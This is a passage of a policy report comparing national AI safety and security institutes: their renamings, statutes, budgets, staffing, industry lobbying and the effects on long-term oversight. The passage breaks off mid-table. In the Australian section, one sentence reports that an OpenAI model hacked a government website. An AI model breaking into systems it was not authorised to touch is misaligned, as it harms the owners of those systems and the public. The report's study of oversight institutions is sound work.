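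Since the change, the network has mainly published guidance on how to test. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed the principles that the network's members agreed on. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They should also test in several languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in others. The members did not agree on how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, or on whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm.

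They completed their first best-practice guide in July 2026, when they met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. The guide, for independent evaluators, covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get a model to show its full ability, keep records and find errors. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also introduces essays by three members, including one by Singapore's institute on testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, and one by the French institute on what to do first when time and computing power are short.

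Canada's essay argued for publishing as much as possible about a test, except details that could help someone build a weapon or get round a safeguard. The month before, the American centre, also a member of the network, had reportedly been told to pause its public reports on models. The network's principles are voluntary, so the other members could respond only by setting a better example.

Pairs of members have continued joint testing. The British and American bodies assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in 2026, and South Korea's institute has studied the safety of AI agents with a Singaporean partner. The whole network does not appear to have published a joint test under its new name. The guidance may improve future tests, but it gives the public no information about any particular model.

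### Safety, action, impact

The summits changed names faster than the institutes did. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in 2023, and South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

Each summit's host chose the title for its own reasons. The agenda had already widened at Seoul, where the leaders' declaration listed innovation and inclusion alongside safety. France added work, culture and AI in the public interest, and wanted to attract investment. India wanted to show what AI could do for poorer countries. One of the seven working groups at its summit covered safe and trusted AI.

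American policy changed over the same period. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain renamed its institute three days after the summit closed. The names of the hosts' own institutes are evidence against the summit titles having caused such changes. India called its summit "Impact" but kept "Safety" in its institute's name, and South Korea also kept the word after leaving it out of its summit's title.

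France put "security" into the name of its institute two weeks before Britain did, and does not seem to have been following anyone. The French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security, but the office that coordinates national defence and security helps to run the institute, so the name refers at least partly to security.

A summit title is used for only a few days of meetings, and the next host can replace it without reorganising any staff. It tells readers more about what the host wants to discuss than about what the testing institutes do. The network planned to meet at the Indian summit to compare its methods, much as it had in San Diego.

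### The institutes of seven countries

The table compares the seven institutes as of late 2026.

| Country | Host | Legal basis | Money or staff | Change of name or remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Staff growing | None known |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Statute since January 2026 | Six technical evaluators | No new name; plans to collect reports of harm |
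| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | S$50 million to start the original centre | Refocus in 2024 |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | Ministerial announcement | C$50 million over five years | None known |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | Ministerial announcement | Work shared among partner institutions | None known |
| France | Defence and national security secretariat, with the economy ministry's business directorate | Government decision | Experts from four existing bodies | New name and structure in 2025 |
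| Australia | Industry ministry | Ministerial announcement | A$29.9 million over four years | None so far, but a separate regulator is planned |

In January 2025, France replaced its 2024 AI Evaluation Center with the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which coordinates the work of the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, a measurement laboratory and a digital regulation unit. Like the UK institute, INESIA is not a separate legal entity.

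In 2025 Canada's new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the country would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. Its safety institute nevertheless kept its name and its announced budget.

The institutes differ greatly in size. Britain has 200 evaluators, the United States 34 and South Korea six, according to a South Korean legislator's figures reported by the business newspaper 이데일리 in *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). The British figure is about twice the number of employees reported in May, so the countries may not have counted the same kinds of staff, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Japan was also adding specialists and computing power, according to 김 (2026) in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*.

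### South Korea's law and its renamed committee

South Korea is the best test of whether a statute stops a body from being renamed, because one law covered both its testing institute and its presidential committee on AI. The president renamed the committee, but the institute stayed as it was.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the law on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. The law combined 19 bills (OECD, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and was to take effect in January 2026. In the text published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025), article 7 provided for a "National Artificial Intelligence Committee" and article 12 for an "AI Safety Institute". Both bodies already existed, since Yoon had set up the committee in September 2024 and the institute had opened that November.

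Lee Jae-myung, from the main opposition party, became president on 4 June 2025. On 4 September a decree created the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee and repealed the rules for the previous committee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*. The law, which was not yet in force, still used the old name.

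Parliament then wrote the committee's reorganisation into the act through an amendment it approved at the end of December (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*). The government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026, two days before the act took effect, so the committee's old name seems never to have been in force as law. In the official English translation from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the committee is now the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, but article 12 still uses the name "AI Safety Institute".

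A statute gives a body little protection when the president's party has a majority in parliament, as Lee's did. The statute still made the change slower and more public than the one Peter Kyle announced in Britain, because Lee needed a decree and then a vote.

The committee's work continued. DigitalToday reported that its 10 subcommittees had held about 300 meetings in the committee's first months. The committee had also produced an action plan for the whole government and arranged for ministries to publish their AI budgets together. The new name came with a larger role in promoting AI, one of Lee's main policies.

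A government that favoured industry had no need to rename the "safety" institute, which had been friendly to industry from the start. The institute is an affiliate of a state-funded research institute, and its first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised at the opening that it would not be a regulator. He wanted it to help Korean companies sell abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Institute Director*, and 24 companies and institutions joined a consortium around it.

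In November 2026, Kim described two years of work in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. The institute had tested models from a national project to build Korean AI. It had also helped assess systems for the technology company Kakao and for the National Assembly before they went into use. It plans to open a website, perhaps in early 2027, where people can report harm from AI.

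But the institute cannot license a model or stop its release, and it has no guaranteed access to models. Kim said companies do not grant access just because the institute wants to test something, so it has to seek access through diplomacy and new rules. He also asked the government for a testing facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share.

The statute has not brought much money either. The science ministry's draft budget for 2027 has 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, which covers more than the institute. 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that this is 0.3% of the ministry's total. The ministry would spend 224 times as much on AI models, computing and data, up from 36 times as much in 2024. Safety spending would still rise by about 36% from the year before, but the ministry is expanding its other spending much faster.

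Another part of the law took months to carry out. Article 11 provides for an AI Policy Center to help the government write policy. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* listed the Policy Center among the unfinished preparations for the act. *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다* (강, 2026) reports that it opened on 30 June 2026, which was five months after the law took effect.

### Why Australia chose the word "safety"

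Australia announced its AI Safety Institute nine months after Britain dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, and almost six months after the United States did the same. No minister has explained why Australia used the word. The most likely reason is that it was fulfilling an old promise and kept the original name.

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said at the announcement that Australia had committed to an institute at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and that "today the government is delivering on that commitment". The industry minister, Ayres, gave the same reason in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025). The Seoul declaration supported such institutes without clearly requiring every country to have one, but these statements are evidence that ministers understood it as an obligation.

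The briefing that officials had prepared for ministers also suggests this. It advised that the announcement would reaffirm Australia's commitments under the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris statements, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). Officials also noted that the network of AI safety institutes would meet in San Diego ten days later. An institute with the standard name would have fitted easily into that network, although the network changed its own name within a fortnight.

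By 2025 "AI safety institute" had also become the usual term for this kind of body. Information Age reported that Australia was following the US and the UK, among others, by creating "its own AI Safety Institute", although neither the US nor the UK still had an institute of that name. Ayres later compared the Australian institute to "the UK and Canadian safety institutes".

The word "safety" was useful at home too. Ministers had dropped the plan for compulsory guardrails and the advisory body that went with it, and the officials' briefing called the institute a "key element" of the country's approach to regulation. The government was not going to pass new AI laws, so it needed to show that it was still protecting people. Ayres and Charlton both spoke of keeping Australians safe. "Security" would have suited that purpose less well and described only part of the institute's job. According to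 Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us*, the institute monitors harm to families, businesses and communities, and supports the agencies responsible for privacy, consumer protection and workers' rights. It also works with the country's signals intelligence agency, much as the British institute does with Britain's.

The institute did not change its name when the network did, and its budget was modest. *AI on a budget* (Dudley-Nicholson) reported that the independent David Pocock, speaking in the Senate, contrasted its A$29.9 million over four years with the British institute's $120 million a year. If the British figure is in Australian dollars, it fits the estimate of about £60 million. Ayres replied that the Australian institute would grow stronger over time. Officials had planned for it to start testing frontier models itself by the end of April 2026, and in July Charlton described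 it as "a national testing capability", according to *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026).

The Australian government changed its approach again within a year. On 15 July 2026 it set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to write new standards into law, including rules for large data centres (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Office of AI*). In September Australians learned that an OpenAI model had hacked a government website. After a review, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Companies would have to report security incidents and let independent evaluators examine their models (Business Standard, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, 2026).

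The regulator could give the institute the guaranteed access to models that its Korean counterpart lacks. Albanese did not explain how the two would fit together, so the regulator could also take over the institute's staff or leave the institute with little to do.

### Why most of the institutes kept their names

Japan, South Korea, Canada and India have had the most stable institutes, and Singapore's has kept the same role since 2024. Australia's has kept its name for only a year. The most likely reason for this stability is that political leaders paid these institutes little attention.

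A small budget does not protect an institute from being renamed. The American centre has had three names, and its budget of US$10 million a year is not much more than that of Canada's institute (about C$10 million) or Australia's (about A$7.5 million).

Legal basis does not explain why some bodies changed and others did not, either. The stable institutes outside South Korea have no statute of their own and rest on the same kinds of government decision as the British and American institutes, which did change. In South Korea, the same act named both the committee and the institute, but only the committee changed. The difference between them was political importance. The committee reports to the president and coordinates one of his main policies, while the institute had six evaluators and was part of a research institute.

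A low profile may also explain why most of the other institutes have kept their names. The British and American bodies test the world's leading models before release, so their findings matter to powerful companies and their names attract attention abroad. The smaller institutes have mostly worked on methods, languages and domestic systems, and a minister would gain little by renaming one of them.

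Changes of governing party, rather than differences in profile, may explain which institutes were renamed. Britain and the United States both elected a new governing party shortly before they renamed their institutes. Japan, Singapore, Canada, India and Australia have each kept the same main governing party since their institutes began. South Korea is the only stable case that has been through a change of party, so the argument for low profile depends heavily on one country, whose institute is only two years old.

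Kim wants the Korean institute to have early access to frontier models, more evaluators and a role in investigating accidents. These changes would make it more useful, but if its low profile has protected it, they would also weaken that protection, because the next president would have more reason to care what it is called and what it publishes.

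## Which causes explain the changes

The changes to these bodies have several causes. Most of the new names came from politicians wanting credit, and national security explains much of the change in the remits of the British and American testing institutes. Neither explains why some bodies lost their members, directors or publications, which mostly happened after a change of the party in power, the departure of a sponsoring minister or a struggle for control inside the White House. There is little evidence that AI companies wanted the US centre weakened, and the largest developers have asked Congress to strengthen it.

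### Seven explanations and how each could fail

The most familiar explanation is that new governments change or close bodies because their predecessors founded them. Lewis found that American agencies were more likely to end under a president who was not from the party that founded them, which supports this explanation. If it is right, changes should come soon after a new party takes office and affect bodies that the other party founded. It doesn't explain changes made by the party that founded the body.

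Ministers may also want credit for something new. In a 1974 book on Congress, the political scientist David Mayhew used the term "credit claiming" for politicians' efforts to make voters believe they are personally responsible for something good. A minister gets little credit for an institute that somebody else opened, but can announce a new name or mission. Ministers who make changes for this reason should announce them prominently, even if the work stays the same, so a quiet change is evidence against this explanation.

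Another possible cause is that the public loses interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) summarises the five-stage "issue-attention cycle" that the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972. At first, a problem exists but few people notice it. It then causes alarm and enthusiasm for solving it, until people realise what a solution would cost. Their interest declines, and the problem gets little attention from then on. If this explanation is right, governments would neglect or close AI bodies after public concern has faded, not while it is at its height.

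Peters and Hogwood studied 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982 and found that a wave of new bodies usually leads to a wave of reorganisation. In commerce, for example, 38% of the changes in the 1930s replaced an existing body with a new one, compared with 76% in the 1940s. Of all 2,071 changes, 973 were replacements and 786 were new bodies, which leaves 312 closures without a replacement. The federal government replaced bodies about three times as often as it closed them without a replacement.

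Peters and Hogwood give four reasons for this pattern. The problem may have gone away, a government that acted quickly may have to correct its mistakes, developing a policy may require replacing the body that runs it, or political priorities may have changed. Only the last reason involves hostility to the original body, so a rename soon after a founding wave is not in itself a sign of hostility. However, their evidence cannot show much about the timing of individual changes, because they counted by decade and the whole history of government AI bodies fits into one decade.

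Terry Moe, another political scientist, argued in 1989 that opponents who cannot prevent a public body's creation try to make it ineffective. Wikisum's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, a set of students' notes on his chapter, lists what such opponents want: a structure that works badly, political control over appointments, and procedures that let them delay decisions. Moe argued that presidents, by contrast, want central control of the bureaucracy, so they add their own layer of structure. If the argument about opponents holds, a body should survive but lose autonomy because of opponents who could not close it.

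The best-known theory of industry pressure comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want. Most AI bodies do not regulate, but his reasoning still applies to them. If industry pressure caused a change, the change should match what companies asked for.

Rivalry with China and other security concerns could also shift a body towards new work. Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when leaders present an issue as a threat to the state to justify special measures. If this is the cause, the body should gain security tasks and partners, and probably funding for that work, while its other work shrinks.

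The most favourable explanation is honest learning. AI changed quickly, and officials may have found that a body's original design no longer suited its job. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians wait for evidence before taking a step that is hard to reverse. If learning drove a change, officials should be able to point to a review, a test result or a new development that prompted it, and the body should be better suited to its job afterwards.

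### Nine cases

The table compares these explanations with nine changes. "Fit" means the main prediction came true. "Partial" means only some of it came true, or the evidence is weak. "Misfit" means the prediction failed or no evidence supports it. In the column on new governments, a new minister from the same party who dropped a predecessor's plan counts as "partial".

| Change | New government | Credit | Fading attention | Weakening by opponents | Industry pressure | National security | Learning |
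|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Council lapses, 2023 | Misfit | Partial | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit | Partial |
| US AI Safety and Security Board dismissed and abolished, 2025 | Fit | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit |
| Australia cancels its advisory body, 2025 | Partial | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit | Partial | Misfit | Misfit |
| UK ethics centre absorbed, 2021–2025 | Partial | Partial | Fit | Partial | Partial | Misfit | Partial |
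| UK taskforce becomes AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Misfit | Fit | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit | Partial | Fit |
| UK institute becomes AI Security Institute, 2025 | Partial | Fit | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit | Fit | Partial |
| US institute becomes CAISI, 2025 | Fit | Fit | Misfit | Partial | Partial | Fit | Misfit |
| US centre partly hollowed out, 2026 | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit | Partial | Misfit | Partial | Misfit |
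| US centre becomes CAISSI, 2026 | Misfit | Fit | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit |

Credit-seeking fits four cases, more than any other cause. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because politicians announce most name changes and nearly always present them as improvements. The three cases it does not fit are more informative. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its advisers by memo, Australian officials kept nominees waiting for months, and nobody has published the instruction that reportedly stopped the US centre's reports. Ministers seeking credit would have had no reason to do any of this so quietly.

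Fading attention explains only the changes to the British ethics centre, where ministers lost interest in its subject as they turned to frontier models. The American changes of 2026 happened while concern about AI was rising. Arguments over slowing frontier AI dominated technology policy that September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" early that month, and on the 29th he signed both the order that led to the American centre's third name and a safety accord with the leading developers.

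Public attention may even have had the opposite effect to the one Downs's theory suggests. In 2026 the British prime minister moved the UK institute into the Cabinet Office, and White House officials began helping to run the US centre. Political leaders have more reason to control a testing institute when voters worry about the technology it tests.

### Changes by the same party and the same president

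Parties undoing each other's work cannot explain six of the eight British changes in the timeline, because those six took place under Conservative governments, which had also founded the bodies involved. The Conservatives changed the taskforce twice within two months, under the same prime minister and technology secretary who had created it.

A weaker version of the theory fits better, in which individual ministers neglect or drop what their predecessors created. James and colleagues found this with other British agencies. Few of the ethics centre's many secretaries of state had any personal stake in it. But British ministers change jobs so often that almost any reorganisation will follow a change of minister. The pattern is more convincing in Australia, where officials dropped the planned advisory body soon after its sponsor left.

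When Peter Kyle renamed the UK institute, he seems to have wanted a Labour version of it more than he wanted to undo a Conservative one. He had promised it a stronger legal position, and its research and staff grew after the renaming. The timing still looks partisan, because Labour made the change seven months after the election.

The first American rename fits the partisan explanation better, but officials nearly kept the word "safety". On 29 May 2025, five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited two sources for that planned name. One had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities. Two days earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said at an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety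 Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He added that the government would not regulate the technology. An administration determined to remove every trace of President Biden's policy probably would not have considered a name with "safety" in it.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. The day after the announcement, Paulo Carvao of Harvard described Lutnick's language as somewhat contradictory (Carvao, 2025). A month later he called the new name a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness (Carvao, 2025). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation emphasised continuity. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie credited support from lawmakers, industry and the public with preserving the institute's "core mission". Lutnick's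 new foreign tasks made it clear that priorities had changed, as Carvao argued, but most of the technical work continued, which supports MacKenzie's view.

The centre got its third name because Trump chose a new term for the technology and the centre's title contained the old one. The whole federal government adopted "super intelligence", although some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump wrote that people who refused to use it would be "THE ENEMY!" The change cannot have been an attempt to erase Biden's mark, because it replaced a name that Trump's own commerce secretary had chosen.

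### What AI companies asked for

The public evidence mostly shows companies lobbying for the US centre, which counts against industry pressure as the cause of its weakening. On 21 October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election, 66 organisations asked congressional leaders to write the institute into law and give it the resources it needed. The letter came from ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and the advocacy group that later welcomed the centre's survival. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Lockheed Martin and several groups that campaign on the dangers of AI.

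The signatories argued that without its own institute, the United States could not lead international work on AI and would risk "letting other countries write the rules". They also wanted certainty about the institute's role. Nvidia, xAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did not sign, but that does not show what their views were.

Support for the centre continued under its second name. In February 2026 Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced their bill to authorise it. The SIIA, a software trade association, urged the Senate to move quickly, according to *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office. The association's Paul Lekas complained that the British institute had ten times the centre's staff and funding. Transformer puts the gap at almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. It counts about $15 million in funds for the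 centre for the year, because a government technology fund had lent it $10 million over two years on top of its annual $10 million.

OpenAI, one of the companies that the centre tests, made the most detailed request. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, called for a permanent centre with its own statute, faster hiring, access to secure government computers and a director who reported to a cabinet secretary. Once the centre had enough capacity, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out that the company also wanted a civilian centre to oversee this work, whereas Trump's order that week gave the National Security Agency the job of evaluating risks.

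OpenAI's proposal also served its own interests. The centre could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If the centre missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The federal framework would also override state laws on the same risks. A company might reasonably prefer one expert office with no veto to many state regulators with different rules.

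Many of the same organisations have lobbied for lighter regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* names 25 backers of plans by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. The plans include the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI developers apply for exemptions from federal rules. Six of the 25 had signed the 2024 letter, including Meta, Microsoft and the trade association that helped to organise it. An organisation can support both the centre and Cruz's plans, since voluntary testing can be an argument against compulsory rules. Backing his plans is therefore evidence that an organisation opposes regulation, but not that it opposes the centre.

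OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024. Roughly half of that was in the first nine months of 2026, and it exceeded what the centre had for the whole year. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". But the companies' positions vary, and these totals don't show what their lobbyists said about the centre.

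No major developer appears to have publicly asked the government to close or weaken the centre, though some may have done so privately. Transformer describes several business leaders and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as among the people competing to influence the president in 2026. Their known arguments were about voluntary standards and access to Anthropic's models, not the centre's future.

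Other evidence also suggests that companies had limited influence over these decisions. Technology executives called for regulation in September 2026, and the president and Congress were slow to respond (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). In November the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, asked the next Congress to set AI safety standards once Democrats take the majority in January (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026). Companies followed the White House on the "super intelligence" name. Salesforce renamed its AIForce product SIForce, even though Trump's order covers only federal agencies (The News International, *Trump's super intelligence rebrand*, 2026).

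Industry pressure therefore explains part of what Lutnick did in 2025. He kept the centre, made it the industry's main contact and told it to oppose foreign regulation, all of which suited the companies. Industry pressure does not explain why the administration let the centre weaken a year later.

The evidence is much weaker for the ethics centre. Nothing public connects the complaints some businesses made in 2018 with the more practical job ministers gave the centre three years later.

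### Whether opponents weakened the US centre

Moe's theory only partly fits the events of 2026. As the theory would predict, the centre survived but lost directors and published less, and political appointees gained more control over it. But the administration had no need to weaken the centre slowly. The centre had no statute, so Lutnick could have closed it in 2025, but he gave it a new list of tasks instead. And not everyone in the White House was hostile, since Michael Kratsios had supported giving it more resources.

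Moe's separate point about presidents fits better, because the White House added its own layer of control over a body that formally belonged to the Commerce Department. Transformer describes the centre as having been sidelined. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before the government cut off foreign access to them, but its findings apparently had little effect on that decision, which the president's advisers fought over. The centre may have lost influence because more powerful officials wanted to make the decisions, without anyone intending to damage it.

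Collin Burns's removal seems to have a more specific cause, the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job, according to *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. The quarrel is not among the seven explanations, and no general theory of public agencies would have predicted it.

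Besides its five-year expiry date, the bill to write the centre into law capped how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed removing the cap and then withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reports. Moe thought that such limits often came from bargaining with opponents. Caution about costs is at least as likely an explanation here, because the committee approved the bill unanimously and Obernolte said the right number of experts was not yet clear.

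### Why the causes are hard to separate

In January 2025 the United States got a new president from another party, who favoured industry and wanted to compete harder with China. On the day he took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed many American politicians. Any of these could explain why the institute's new tasks concentrated on adversaries' models. Because they all happened within a few days, we can't tell from the timing which of them did.

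Nine cases are also too few to separate seven causes. If each cause is either present or absent, they can combine in 128 ways, and nine cases cover at most nine of them. The cases influenced each other, too. Two involve the same American centre in the same year, four were the responsibility of the same British ministry, and the American government dropped the word "safety" a few months after watching Britain do so.

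Another weakness is looking only at bodies that changed, because the supposed causes were sometimes present for bodies that stayed the same. South Korea's testing institute kept its name after a change of party, and Canada's kept its name after the government turned towards growth, so neither cause is enough on its own.

Officials' explanations are weak evidence of why these bodies change. Ministers have an interest in describing a change as an improvement, and the most damaging American decisions came with no official reason. Changes in a body's work are better evidence. For example, the UK institute published more about loss of control after it became a security institute, which makes it unlikely that Kyle wanted to end research on AI safety.

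### What fits each kind of body

The best explanation for the changes to advisory councils is that they lost their sponsors and were easy to let go. Trump's officials dismissed advisers whom Biden's had appointed, and Australia's new industry minister had no commitment to his predecessor's plan. The British AI Council ended mainly because ministers had turned to the taskforce for expertise instead, so learning played some part there. Councils that closed on schedule had finished their work, which is close to the first of Peters and Hogwood's four reasons, so their closure needs no political explanation.

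Declining interest in data ethics and a growing emphasis on economic growth best explain why the British ethics centre was absorbed. France's digital ethics committee became permanent in the same period, even though frontier AI was drawing attention there too, so fading interest in data ethics does not always lead to absorption. Agencies outside Britain and AI have also been absorbed. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2019) notes that the United States Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lost their separate identities in 1999, when the US State Department took over their functions. The explanation for the British case is plausible but largely untested, because the cases include only one absorbed ethics centre.

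The changes to testing institutes' names, remits and independence have different explanations. Credit-seeking best explains the new names. National security explains much of the change in remits. In the American case, it also explains which results are still public, since the centre kept publishing assessments of Chinese models after it stopped publishing reports on American ones. But the focus on security has not brought the centre much money, although one would expect it to if rivalry with China were the main motive. The government gave some of the most sensitive work to the National Security Agency instead.

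Leaders' desire for control as AI became more politically important best explains the loss of independence in 2026. More attention need not harm an institute. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a frightening incident might produce "a lot of interest in suddenly beefing up" the American centre. Concern about AI brought the British institute more money as well as closer supervision, while the American centre has so far received only closer supervision.

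## What the changes do to long-term oversight

Governments will probably have to oversee advanced AI for decades, which requires skilled staff, access to models before release, tests that researchers repeat so they can compare results, a public record, and freedom to report bad news. Renaming the bodies has done little harm to any of these. The clearest damage is in the United States, where the testing centre lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing results on American models. Access to models has held up best, although companies could withdraw it at any time.

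### Skilled staff

Employees of a testing institute carry much of its knowledge in their heads, such as why they designed a test a certain way, which results they distrust, and whom to call at each company. A reorganisation can drive them out, because people who are unsure about their jobs look for new ones, and AI researchers have plenty of offers.

The best evidence of what happens when a government research body loses many experts at once comes from the US Department of Agriculture. In 2019 it moved most posts at two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City and gave staff about four months to decide whether to go. About 75% of those affected refused to move and left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020). One of the two agencies, the Economic Research Service, had 165 economists in September 2018 and 131 a year later.

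It had 168 by September 2021, according to *Agency Relocations* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. But 66% of its permanent full-time staff had worked there for two years or less, up from 16% before the move. Both agencies had also lost managers, and officials told the auditors that too few remained to make decisions about hiring.

A rename or a new reporting line should cause far fewer departures than an order to move 1,500 kilometres, which no AI body has given its staff. The UK institute grew after its 2025 rename. Jade Leung stepped down as its chief technology officer two months after its 2026 move, but the Cabinet Office said she did so for personal reasons, so her departure is poor evidence that the move did harm.

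The US centre's situation is more like that of the agricultural agencies. ABC News reported that the centre had "experienced departures" but did not say how many. It has no permanent director, so it probably has the same trouble hiring that the agricultural agencies had without their managers.

### Access to models before release

A rename could threaten the access that companies give voluntarily, because each agreement covers a particular body and purpose, and companies may trust a particular director more than the institution.

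So far this has not happened. Both institutes have signed new agreements with developers since they were renamed in 2025. Developers have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with both governments, regardless of the institutes' names.

Political control may even have widened the US government's access to frontier models, since President Trump's June 2026 order asked developers to submit new models for review. So the government may be learning more about these models while telling the public less about them.

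Because access is voluntary, a company that disliked a result could also delay the next test without breaking any law. This weakness would exist even if the testing body had never been reorganised.

### Comparable tests

A single test result soon goes out of date. If a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, researchers learn little from the score until they give last year's model the same tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts. These year-to-year comparisons can end when a body is refocused or loses the people who ran the first test. Some gaps are permanent because outsiders can no longer test old models once developers withdraw them.

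The AI Security Institute has kept at least one useful series of comparable measurements going through changes in its leadership. Through most of 2025, it found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking. For two Chinese models in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the gap was 4 to 7 months. Governments can use these measurements to estimate how long they have to prepare after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model.

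The US centre estimated that GLM-5.2 lags by about four months in hacking, which is at the short end of the British range and provides a rough check on it. Two governments that test the same model can catch each other's mistakes only if both publish their results.

The public can no longer make that check for American models. The centre may still be running the tests, in which case a later director could complete the series by publishing the missing results. But the UK institute never published any of its planned tests for bias, so there is no official baseline for the models of 2023 and 2024. University researchers have studied bias in many released models, which makes the loss smaller, but they lacked the institute's pre-release access.

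### The public record

Renaming makes a record harder to follow. The summary on NIST's retitled AI page now describes "super intelligence efforts", though the work it lists is ordinary research, testing, guidelines and standards. A reader who saw only the page's original date, 2017, might think NIST had been studying superintelligence since then.

The UK institute's website had the opposite problem. When the institute posted the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell on 30 November 2026, the foot of the page still described it as part of the science ministry, which the government had abolished in July. Both cases inconvenience researchers, but neither hides any findings. The institute also left up its posts from before the 2025 rename, so anyone can compare its work under the two names.

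Removing information does more harm than relabelling it. After the US Commerce Department took down its description of the centre's testing agreements, outsiders knew less about what the centre was supposed to test, and once publication stopped, they also knew less about what it found.

### Freedom to report bad news

An institute's managers may soften or delay a finding if they expect to lose money or their jobs over it. In Britain, the prime minister's office published de Zoete and Burnikell's warning about loss of control one day after it was dated, but the prime minister had requested it.

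The institute could find a serious fault in a model that its own department, the Cabinet Office, wants civil servants to use. According to the UK government, the Cabinet Office has led the adoption of AI across the civil service since July 2026, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. The move did not create this conflict, because the science ministry had similar aims. Leung had been both the institute's technical head and the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave the institute influence but made it harder to keep its findings separate from government policy.

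In the United States, the halt to publication could also discourage staff from pressing unwelcome findings if they expect nobody outside the government to read them.

### What reorganisations cost

Most research on the cost of reorganising government is about whole departments. The Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010) estimated the cost of four British reorganisations, using interviews and published accounts because the departments had not tracked the costs.

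| New department | Year | Estimated cost | Share of administrative budget |
|---|---|---|---|
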